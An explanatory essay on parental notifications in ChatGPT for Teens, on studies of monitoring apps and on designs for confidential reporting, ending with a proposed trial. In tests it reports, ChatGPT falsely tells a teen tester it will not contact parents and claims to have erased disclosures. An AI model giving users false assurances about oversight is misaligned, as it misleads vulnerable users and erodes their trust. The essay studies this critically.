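The complete lack of notifications on the new accounts is more worrying, but OpenAI disputes that result. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that the company thinks most of this testing may have finished before the parental controls were active. Tech Times UK quotes OpenAI as saying that linking accounts can take several hours because the company checks the parent's identity to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult. Once the accounts are linked, OpenAI aims to notify parents within an hour.

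The institute learned about the activation delay, which OpenAI put at about three hours, only after finishing its tests. It checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. The institute's director, Tom Siegel, says in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that several accounts were past the activation period and still produced no alerts.

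The strength of this evidence depends on how many accounts had been linked for long enough. If there were 13, a system that catches one in five such conversations would have had only about a 5% chance of missing them all. If there were six, the same would be true of a system that catches two in five. The test is therefore good evidence against a system that catches most conversations of this kind, but a system that catches a quarter of them could have produced the same result. The evidence may be weaker still, because this calculation treats the conversations as independent when they were based on only four characters.

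The eating-disorder notifications didn't start until September 10, so a conversation about eating before then could not have triggered one.

The institute concludes that notifications seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a single conversation is. This is plausible, since OpenAI describes in another post "safety summaries" that it developed because some risks become clear only across separate conversations. But those summaries are meant to improve ChatGPT's replies, so their existence doesn't show that the notifications use them.

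The older accounts had also been linked for weeks, and the testers had paid for them, while the new ones were free. The institute warns that a teenager who has used ChatGPT for months, but only for homework and hobbies, may be no better protected than the new accounts, but neither test included such an account.

ABC News notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies, including some whose products it evaluates. The Youth AI Safety Institute says in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* that it keeps complete editorial independence. OpenAI's money would be more likely to soften the verdict than harden it, although competitors' money could do the opposite. The uncertainty about when the accounts became active is a bigger reason for caution.

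### The teenager has to tell the chatbot

Notifications can alert parents to something a teenager hasn't told them, but only if the teenager has disclosed it to the chatbot, using an account they have agreed to link.

The invented example assumed that all 100 teenagers in danger wrote about it. Suppose instead that only 40 do so on a linked account, while the other 60 keep it to themselves, use another chatbot or never linked their accounts. The software flags 36 of the 40, and lenient reviewers approve notifications for about 32, so the parents of the other 68 hear nothing. The roughly 50 false notifications would still go out, so the share of notifications that are correct would drop from 62% to about 39%. Even if the software and the reviewers caught everyone who wrote about being in danger on a linked account, the parents of 60 teenagers would still hear nothing.

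Common Sense Media pointed out in an October 2025 assessment that before the software can help, parents need to know the controls exist, link the accounts and get their teenager's permission.

A teenager may also have registered as an adult. The institute's testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and told ChatGPT they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age, but the accounts never switched to the teen version. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI responded that its age prediction uses several signals and can take up to two weeks. The testers may have stopped too early, but two weeks is a long time for a 13-year-old in trouble to be using the adult version.

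The software can pick up information that a teenager reveals without meaning to, such as when a boy asks how to hide weight loss from his mother. In this respect, it can detect more than a parent who waits for a child to talk.

But OpenAI's detection software may miss hints. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), an evaluation of chatbots in simulated conversations with teenagers, found that chatbots without special instructions about teenage users failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases (225 of 435). Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) found that chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but still could not safely deal with the full range of mental health conditions. Both evaluations tested chatbots' replies rather than OpenAI's separate detection software, which might do better or worse.

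The chatbot's replies still affect what there is to detect. Before ChatGPT for Teens launched, nearly all of ChatGPT's replies to the prompts that warranted a crisis resource contained a question, often about the teenager's safety. After the launch, only 13% did. A girl who writes that she feels awful may say much more if the chatbot asks whether she is safe right now. If it doesn't ask, neither the software nor a reviewer will see what she would have answered.

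Despite these limits, notifications can detect some problems that a parent's questions can't. About one in eight young users in the Australian survey had told an AI tool something they had told nobody else. If one of them is in danger, the company may be the only overseer with any information about it.

A chatbot can also encourage teenagers to tell someone themselves. In the institute's tests with prompts that warranted a crisis resource, the share of replies that encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% before the launch to 94% afterwards, while the share that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%. These replies would reach teenagers who have never linked an account, although nobody knows how many would follow the advice.

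### Do users say less if they know about the alerts?

There seems to be no published study of whether teenagers who know about these notifications confide less in a chatbot or switch to another one, only predictions like those from Yu and colleagues' interviews.

Yu and colleagues also cite an analysis of children's reviews of parental control apps. 76% of the reviews gave one star, and many described harm to the child's relationship with their parents. But children who are content with such an app have little reason to review it, and many of these apps restrict or track far more than ChatGPT's notifications do.

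Namvarpour and colleagues analyzed Reddit posts that included complaints about age restrictions on companion chatbots. Some users accepted limits on sexual content but objected to also losing emotional support and creative role-play. They were reacting to losing a service, though, and a teenager who still gets the same replies may care less about a notification that will probably never be sent.

In the randomized experiment, doctors' promises made students only modestly more willing to discuss sensitive subjects, which suggests that expectations of privacy matter, but perhaps not greatly. The effect may be larger for teenagers who chose a chatbot because they expected it to tell nobody, or smaller for those who don't think about who might read what they write.

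Some users may not know about the notifications, or may get the wrong idea from the chatbot. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that, on a linked account with notifications turned on, ChatGPT told a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact the parents. On another linked account, a tester described symptoms of psychosis, claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT not to tell anyone. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, but it also recommended talking to an adult.

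A false promise of this kind could make the software more effective in the short run, since a girl who feels safe may write more openly. But if her father then gets a notification, she will learn that the promise was false. She may stop confiding in the chatbot, and if she suspects that her father knew how it worked, she may trust him less too.

A teenager whose father has received a notification could easily avoid the next one by using a different chatbot. He is told if she unlinks her account, but not if she switches. OpenAI could count how many teenagers unlink their accounts after a notification, or stop writing about the subject that triggered it, but finding out how many moved to a competitor would require following the teenagers themselves.

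### When a notification feels like a punishment

Besides notifying parents, OpenAI may close the account of a user who appears to be planning violence, ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. It notifies the police if it believes there is an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal against a ban. OpenAI distinguishes permanent closures from suspensions, which limit access temporarily.

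These measures make sense against someone who wants help with an attack, and the threat of them may deter some people from asking. But suppose a boy is frightened by his own thoughts about hurting a classmate and wants to talk to somebody about them. If he describes them to ChatGPT, he could lose his account, his parents could find out, and the police might come to his house. In the earlier model of Nora's decision, all of this would be part of the penalty for reporting. The reviewers are supposed to tell him apart from someone with a plan, but he can't be sure they will.

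A parent can turn a self-harm notification into a punishment by getting angry or taking the phone, even though the notification doesn't involve a ban. OpenAI sensibly advises parents to listen without judgment, but it can't make them do so. For some teenagers, the notification could be dangerous. One of the institute's invented characters lived with an abusive father, and a real girl in her position might be less safe if her father learned what she had written. She could refuse to link her account to his, but he might force her to accept.

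Even so, the case for notifying someone is strong in an emergency. If Nora intended to kill herself that night, her father could stay with her or take her to a hospital, which no chatbot can do. That could save her life, though she might be furious and tell him less for months. The case is even stronger for violence against others, because the boy's classmate never agreed to be put at risk to protect the boy's privacy.

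The case for sending an alert is weaker when nobody is in immediate danger, and it also depends on who receives the alert. A mistaken call to the police can do much more harm than a mistaken notification to a parent, which usually leads to an awkward conversation. It is reasonable to require better evidence before calling the police, as OpenAI does by limiting these referrals to imminent and credible risks.

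A notification also has to arrive in time. When the Youth AI Safety Institute evaluated AI mental health apps for teenagers, an explicit disclosure of this kind led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. ChatGPT has far more users, and a notification within OpenAI's one-hour target could still save a life. The notification that arrived three days late would have been little use in an emergency, but the teenager would still have found out that her parent had been told.

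The parent may also be asleep or out of reach, and a notification doesn't help until someone reads it. When OpenAI launched the notifications in 2025, it said it was still working out when to contact emergency services about an imminent threat to life if it could not reach a parent.

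## How should oversight be designed when it needs the user's cooperation?

Most oversight works only while Nora cooperates, because she can unlink her account, switch to another chatbot, or tell her current one less. Its designers have to decide what the overseer sees, whether the user knows the rules, who receives reports, what happens to the people who make them, and when danger overrides a promise of confidentiality.

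### What the overseer sees

An overseer could see full transcripts, summaries, or only alerts about particular dangers. For *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026), Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues interviewed 24 American parents of children aged 6 to 18 about what they wanted to know and how they wanted a chatbot to behave.

The researchers used a language model to write short exchanges between invented children and a chatbot. Four other parents rated 66 of these, and the researchers kept 12 that seemed realistic and that the four disagreed about. In the interviews, parents read as many of the 12 as they could in 45 minutes. They could ask for more than one item in the table.

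| What parents wanted | Parents (out of 24) |
|---|---|
| **To know about the chat** | |
| Alerts about worrying activity | 20 |
| Full transcripts afterward | 13 |
| Summaries | 8 |
| **From the chatbot** | |
| Correct the child's understanding, for instance by explaining the risk | 19 |
| Ask what the child means, or offer emotional support | 17 |
| Send the child to a parent, another adult or a helpline | 16 |
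| Refuse, or leave out harmful suggestions | 14 |

Parents of younger children asked for transcripts more often, while parents of older children tended to prefer alerts. Many parents wanted the chatbot to do more than refuse. One parent thought a chatbot must be broken if it refused to tell a fictional child how to open a door without a key and didn't ask why the child wanted to know.

These results are hard to apply to Nora. Most of the 12 exchanges involve mischief or physical danger, such as starting a fire or hacking an account. Each exchange is one question and one reply, so none shows a conversation that gets worse over two hours. The researchers also didn't ask any children what they would accept, and they left the question of how monitoring affects children's willingness to disclose for future research.

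An earlier study of text-message monitoring did ask children. *Circle of Trust* (Ghosh, Hughes and Wisniewski, 2020) compares two apps tried by 17 parents and their children, aged 9 to 17. One app showed parents every message. The researchers designed the other, in which parent and child agreed on which contacts to trust. For those contacts, the parent saw only summaries and messages that software flagged as risky.

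Parents and children both found the researchers' app less invasive and less likely to damage trust, and were more willing to use it. Many children said they would be uncomfortable texting if their parents could read everything, and some would have moved to another messaging service. But some parents of younger children preferred to see every message, and a 10-year-old girl agreed that this would be better for children her age.

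Neither parents nor children saw a significant difference in how well the two apps dealt with online risks. Summaries may still catch less than full access, because a study of 17 pairs can reliably detect only large differences. These were also first impressions, since no family used either app long enough to find out what it missed.

Studies of families that already use such apps have a different problem, which is that cause and effect are hard to separate. Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2018), in *A matter of control or safety?*, surveyed 215 parents and their teenagers. Teenagers whose parents used monitoring apps reported more online victimization and more trouble with peers. The apps may have done harm, but some parents may have installed them because their teenagers were already being bullied.

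With full transcripts, nobody has to decide beforehand what counts as a danger, but a parent can still misread them. For *Social Media Use and Monitoring for Adolescents With Depression*, Biernesser, Montano and colleagues (2020) interviewed 23 adolescents in treatment for depression and 23 parents in 2013 and 2014. The adolescents described social media as a place to express their feelings honestly, while parents saw much of what the adolescents posted as inconsequential or as something to do when bored. Nora's father could similarly read all two hours of her chat and conclude that she was being dramatic.

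Keeping transcripts also creates a copy of very private material. *Protection or punishment?* (2021) cites an analysis of 46 parental control apps, 72% of which shared data with third parties that their privacy policies didn't mention. A father who installs such an app to protect his daughter may also be giving her private information to advertisers.

Summaries reveal less, but they can still reveal too much. A weekly list of topics that includes "sexual orientation" could expose a teenager to parents who would throw him out. Alerts limited to serious danger avoid this, but they miss whatever the software doesn't recognize, as the tests of ChatGPT for Teens showed.

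### Whether the user knows the rules

Secret surveillance works best until the user discovers it. If Nora doesn't know that her father reads her chats, she has no reason to write them differently. But secret surveillance can't deter her, and her father can't easily use what he learns without revealing how he learned it.

*Safety vs. Surveillance* (Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2018), an analysis of children's app reviews that Yu and colleagues cite, gives some idea of what children object to. It covers 736 reviews by children, found among more than 29,000. Among the unfavorable ones, 35% complained that the app was too restrictive and 23% that it invaded their privacy. Another 14% said parents should have talked to them or trusted them instead, and one reviewer pointed out that a mother can always just ask to go through the phone.

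Of the 155 favorable reviews, 23% said an app helped the child control a habit, such as spending too long on the phone, and 12% said the app made negotiating easier or gave the child more freedom. One child's parents wouldn't have allowed a tablet without the app. So children don't reject every control, though the reviews can't show how many would accept one. More than a quarter of the reviews were about a single app for limiting screen time.

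Letting a teenager help set the rules is difficult. *Towards Resilience and Autonomy-based Approaches for Adolescents Online Safety* (2025) describes a test of an app that let parents and teenagers oversee each other's phones. The teenagers usually solved the family's technical problems, but they still felt it wasn't their place to oversee their parents. Nora may likewise think she has no choice if her father invites her to agree to a rule.

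Nora's father can at least tell her what he will see and when that might change. Driscoll and colleagues propose making privacy the default and requiring parents who want to see more to give a purpose and a time limit. After an alert, for example, he would first check in with her. If he was still worried, he could get access to her chats for two weeks, with her knowledge. Two weeks is only an illustration, and a frightened parent may keep finding reasons to extend the access.

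When the rules are open, a user who knows what triggers an alert can avoid writing it. A company can reduce this problem by explaining which dangers it looks for without publishing the words or patterns its software uses to detect them. But a teenager who doesn't want her parents to hear about self-harm will still know not to mention it.

### Who receives a report

Most teenagers would turn to a parent first, but some of the experts Yu and colleagues interviewed warned that some parents would overreact or wouldn't know how to handle a sensitive subject. One expert suggested letting young people chat directly with a human professional. Child safety experts in *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) also valued replies that pointed to a helpline, and one noted that some young people may not feel comfortable asking their parents.

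The number of young people this applies to probably varies widely by place. In a survey of 362 Indian adolescents for *Designing Mental-Health Chatbots for Indian Adolescents* (2025), 64% described their parents as supportive. Only 12% said they would feel inadequate if they sought therapy, but 41% said they would worry about negative reactions from others. An adolescent with that worry may care less about how kind the recipient is than about whether the recipient will tell anyone else.

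A clinician can offer limited confidentiality and help a family agree on rules. Biernesser and colleagues recommend that clinicians help depressed adolescents and their parents find a form of monitoring that both can accept. Nora's family may not have a clinician. A school counselor is easier to reach and could do something about the friends who dropped her, but if the school punishes students for using chatbots, she may not trust the counselor to keep her report separate from discipline.

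The company that runs the chatbot can't comfort her in person, but only it can correct the chatbot's behavior and check whether other users got similar replies. It could do this without telling her parents who reported the problem, or even knowing her name. An employer could divide the work in a similar way. The security team needs to know that somebody pasted customer records into a chatbot, but the manager who writes that person's performance review may not need to.

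One easy improvement would be to let each teenager name a second adult in advance. *Moving Beyond Parental Control toward Community-based Approaches to Adolescent Online Safety* (2025) argues for involving relatives, friends and neighbors, and one parent interviewed by Driscoll and colleagues suggested a trusted older sibling. If Nora had chosen her aunt, she could tell someone who loves her and doesn't control her phone. But the aunt would need to know what she had agreed to, and Nora's father might resent finding out later.

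### What happens to the person who reports

The most predictable consequence for Nora is losing the app. Restriction was the most common strategy in the parents' posts that Berkane and colleagues analyzed (39%), and parents typically blocked or deleted an app after discovering it. A parent who does this may be right about the app, but a teenager who expects it has a reason to keep quiet. Since leniency works for pilots, removing that reason may work here too.

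A company could promise never to close an account because its owner reported a harmful conversation, just as a parent could promise not to take away a child's phone for the same reason.

The hard case is a chatbot that really is dangerous for her, which her father shouldn't leave on her phone just because she was honest. He could block the character that upset her, or agree with her on a break from the app, and tell her how she can get it back. She can more easily tell him about a problem if she risks a short break with a known end rather than a permanent ban. He should also help her find other company for the evenings when she would have used the app.

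A protected report also needs a visible result. If Nora presses a button and gets only an automatic thank-you, she has taken a risk for nothing. She should find out who read her report, what they did about it, and whether anyone will contact her.

### When confidentiality gives way to danger

Anyone who promises users confidentiality has to decide when to break it. The experts Yu and colleagues interviewed agreed that ordinary sadness or loneliness isn't a reason to tell parents, but they disagreed about suicide and self-harm. One thought a chatbot service should report any mention of suicide, as a counselor would. Another would respond to a fleeting mention by suggesting a helpline, and tell parents only if it became a pattern. A third pointed out that clinicians distinguish vague negative feelings from specific plans.

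*SAFE-Teen* evaluates chatbots' replies using finer criteria, which separate suicidal thoughts, intent, preparation, attempts, and self-injury without suicidal intent, and also cover danger from another person, such as abuse. A reporting system could use the same distinctions. If Nora wrote that nobody would miss her, a trained person could ask whether she had thought of killing herself. If she had made a plan or collected pills, that person would get her help at once, even if she objected.

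A high threshold for breaking confidentiality leaves some people in danger without help, because not everyone announces a plan, but a low one makes confidentiality nearly useless, because almost any painful conversation could reach a parent. Meeting the threshold also shouldn't automatically determine who gets told. If a girl reports that her father hits her, the danger justifies breaking confidentiality, but the notification shouldn't go to him.

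A counselor could explain these limits before Nora writes anything, and promise to tell her, if possible, before telling anyone else.

### When stronger surveillance is justified

Asking for cooperation makes little sense with a seven-year-old, who can't judge what a chatbot is or weigh the rules for using it. A parent can sit beside a child that age, and reading the transcript afterward intrudes much less on the child's privacy than it would at 15. Parents seldom seem to sit in, though. Only four of the 139 posts from parenting forums described a parent joining the conversation with the chatbot.

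Acute danger can justify reading an older child's chats too. One parent in those posts searched a child's phone after the child had self-harmed, and found an AI companion app. In such a case, the chance that the child will hide more later is a poor reason not to read the chats, but the justification ends once the danger has passed.

Abuse at home is a reason for stronger surveillance by someone outside the home. A girl may be too frightened to report her father, and he may be able to read anything she writes. Software that detected signs of abuse could alert trained reviewers, who could contact child protection services without notifying him. A false accusation can also harm a family, so the reviewers would need more evidence than a line from a story.

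Users who don't recognize a harm won't report it, and vulnerable teenagers may be especially likely to find a harmful chatbot comforting. *I am here for you* (2025) compared a warm, friend-like chatbot style with one that was open about being a machine. About 67% of adolescents and 53% of parents preferred the friend-like style, which appealed especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. A record of how long such a teenager spends with the chatbot each night might be enough to start a conversation, without anyone reading the chats.

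An employer can catch errors that employees don't recognize by checking a sample of their work, which doesn't require reading their chats either.

### Two designs for the same night

Suppose Nora's conversation could take place under either of two systems. In the *open-log design*, her father can read every chat, and the company closes the account if it finds anything harmful. In the *protected-report design*, he gets an alert only if reviewers see signs of serious danger. Nora can also send any conversation to a counselor without losing her account, and the counselor tells her father only if she agrees or someone is in danger.

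An advantage of the open-log design is that Nora's father might read the chat on Wednesday evening and help her, even though she has said nothing. But he has to look on the right day and understand what he reads. Nora also knows that he can look, so she may delete the chat or use a service he doesn't know about. Even if everything works, she loses the account and has a good reason to use a different one next time.

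Under the protected-report design, an alert may never come, because Nora didn't announce a plan. She can ask for help without losing her account, and if she does, the company can also find out why its chatbot agreed that nobody would miss her. If she says nothing, her father won't learn anything new.

The designs would help and miss different people.

| User (invented) | Open-log design | Protected-report design |
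|---|---|---|
| Nora, frightened but afraid of losing her account | Helped if her father reads the chat in time | Helped if she reports it |
| A boy who finds the same replies comforting | Helped if a parent reads the chat and sees the problem | Missed unless an alert comes |
| A boy who writes at 2 a.m. that he has a plan to kill himself | Missed until a parent reads it | Helped if the alert works and somebody is awake |
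| A girl with an abusive father | In more danger if he reads what she wrote about him | Helped if she reports and no alert goes to him |
| A girl who uses a chatbot that nobody oversees | Missed | Helped only if the counselor accepts reports about any chatbot |
| An eight-year-old | Often helped | Often missed |

For most teenagers, the protected-report design seems the better starting point. It can reach some who would hide from an open log, and parents can still temporarily get more access if there is a reason. It is weakest for the boy who feels comforted, but a weekly record of the time he spends with the chatbot would give his parents a chance to notice. For the eight-year-old, anything but close supervision would be hard to defend.

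### Why the number of reports misleads

A company or school that introduces protected reporting will want to know whether it works, and the number of reports is the easiest thing to count. It depends on three quantities:

*reports* = *users* × *share harmed* × *share of those harmed who report*

Suppose 50 of 1,000 users are harmed and 10% of them report it, producing 5 reports. If easier reporting raises that share to 40%, there will be 20 reports. The number of users harmed is the same, but a newspaper could truthfully write that reports of harm had quadrupled. A company that wanted to avoid that headline could make reporting harder, which would improve its figures without reducing harm.

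An increase in reports doesn't prove success either, because the people most at risk may report least. Suppose 40 of the 50 had an unpleasant conversation and 10 had a dangerous one. Before the change, 4 of the 40 and 1 of the 10 report it. Afterward, 19 of the 40 do, but still only 1 of the 10. The total has again risen from 5 to 20, but nine people who had dangerous conversations are still without help.

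This pattern is plausible, since the pupils in Northern Ireland who drank every week also hid more from their parents.

To interpret the number of reports, an overseer needs a separate estimate of how many people were harmed. An anonymous survey can provide one, although it will miss people who don't recognize the harm. Tracking how many reports led to help, and how quickly, is also worthwhile.

### A trial that could compare designs

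The two designs differ in what the overseer sees and in what happens after a report, so a trial that only compared them couldn't show which difference mattered. Randomly assigning families to one of four groups would be better.

| | Usual response to a report | Protected reporting |
|---|---|---|
| **Parents can read full transcripts** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Parents get alerts about serious danger only** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

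The participants would be 13- to 17-year-olds who already use a chatbot, each with a parent, and both would have to agree to take part. In the protected groups, the company would promise not to close an account because of a report, parents would promise not to take the phone, and teenagers could report to a counselor. In the other groups, parents and the company would respond as they normally do, because it would be wrong to require them to punish anyone. All four groups would keep emergency alerts, and teenagers whom a parent's access could endanger shouldn't take part.

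The main outcome should be the share of *all* participants who, during one year, had a seriously harmful exchange and got no help from a person within a week. A design can lower this share by preventing harm or by getting help to those harmed. Calculating the share only among people who were harmed would be misleading, because a design that prevented the milder cases would leave a group that was harder to help.

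Researchers would measure this with monthly surveys about every chatbot the teenager used, not just the one in the trial. Parents wouldn't see the answers, except in an emergency. Teenagers whose parents read their transcripts might also be less honest with researchers, which would make this kind of oversight look safer than it is. As a check, trained raters could read a random sample of conversations from all four groups, with the participants' consent and without knowing which group each teenager was in.

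The researchers should also measure:

- how many teenagers told an overseer, and how long it took
- how many deleted chats or moved to another chatbot
- secrecy, depressive symptoms, and trust between parent and child
- false alarms, and what parents did after them
- whether parents and the company kept their promises

Suppose 50 in 1,000 participants have a seriously harmful exchange during the year. If protected reporting raised the share of them who get help from 30% to 45%, the number who have such an exchange but get no help would fall from 35 to 27.5 per 1,000. The trial would need about 8,400 teenagers with protected reporting and 8,400 without, or 4,200 in each of the four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It could use the same participants to compare transcripts with alerts.

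Only a large AI company could easily recruit that many families, but independent researchers would have to control the data and publish the results. A smaller trial could recruit teenagers at higher risk, for instance through clinics. If 200 in 1,000 had a harmful exchange and the other assumptions stayed the same, about 1,900 in each group would be enough. The results might not apply to teenagers in general, but they would apply to those for whom the choice of design matters most.

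Suicides are too rare for even the larger trial to show whether a design prevents them. An independent committee should still review every death, serious injury and report of abuse during the trial, and stop the trial for any group in which teenagers are clearly coming to more harm.
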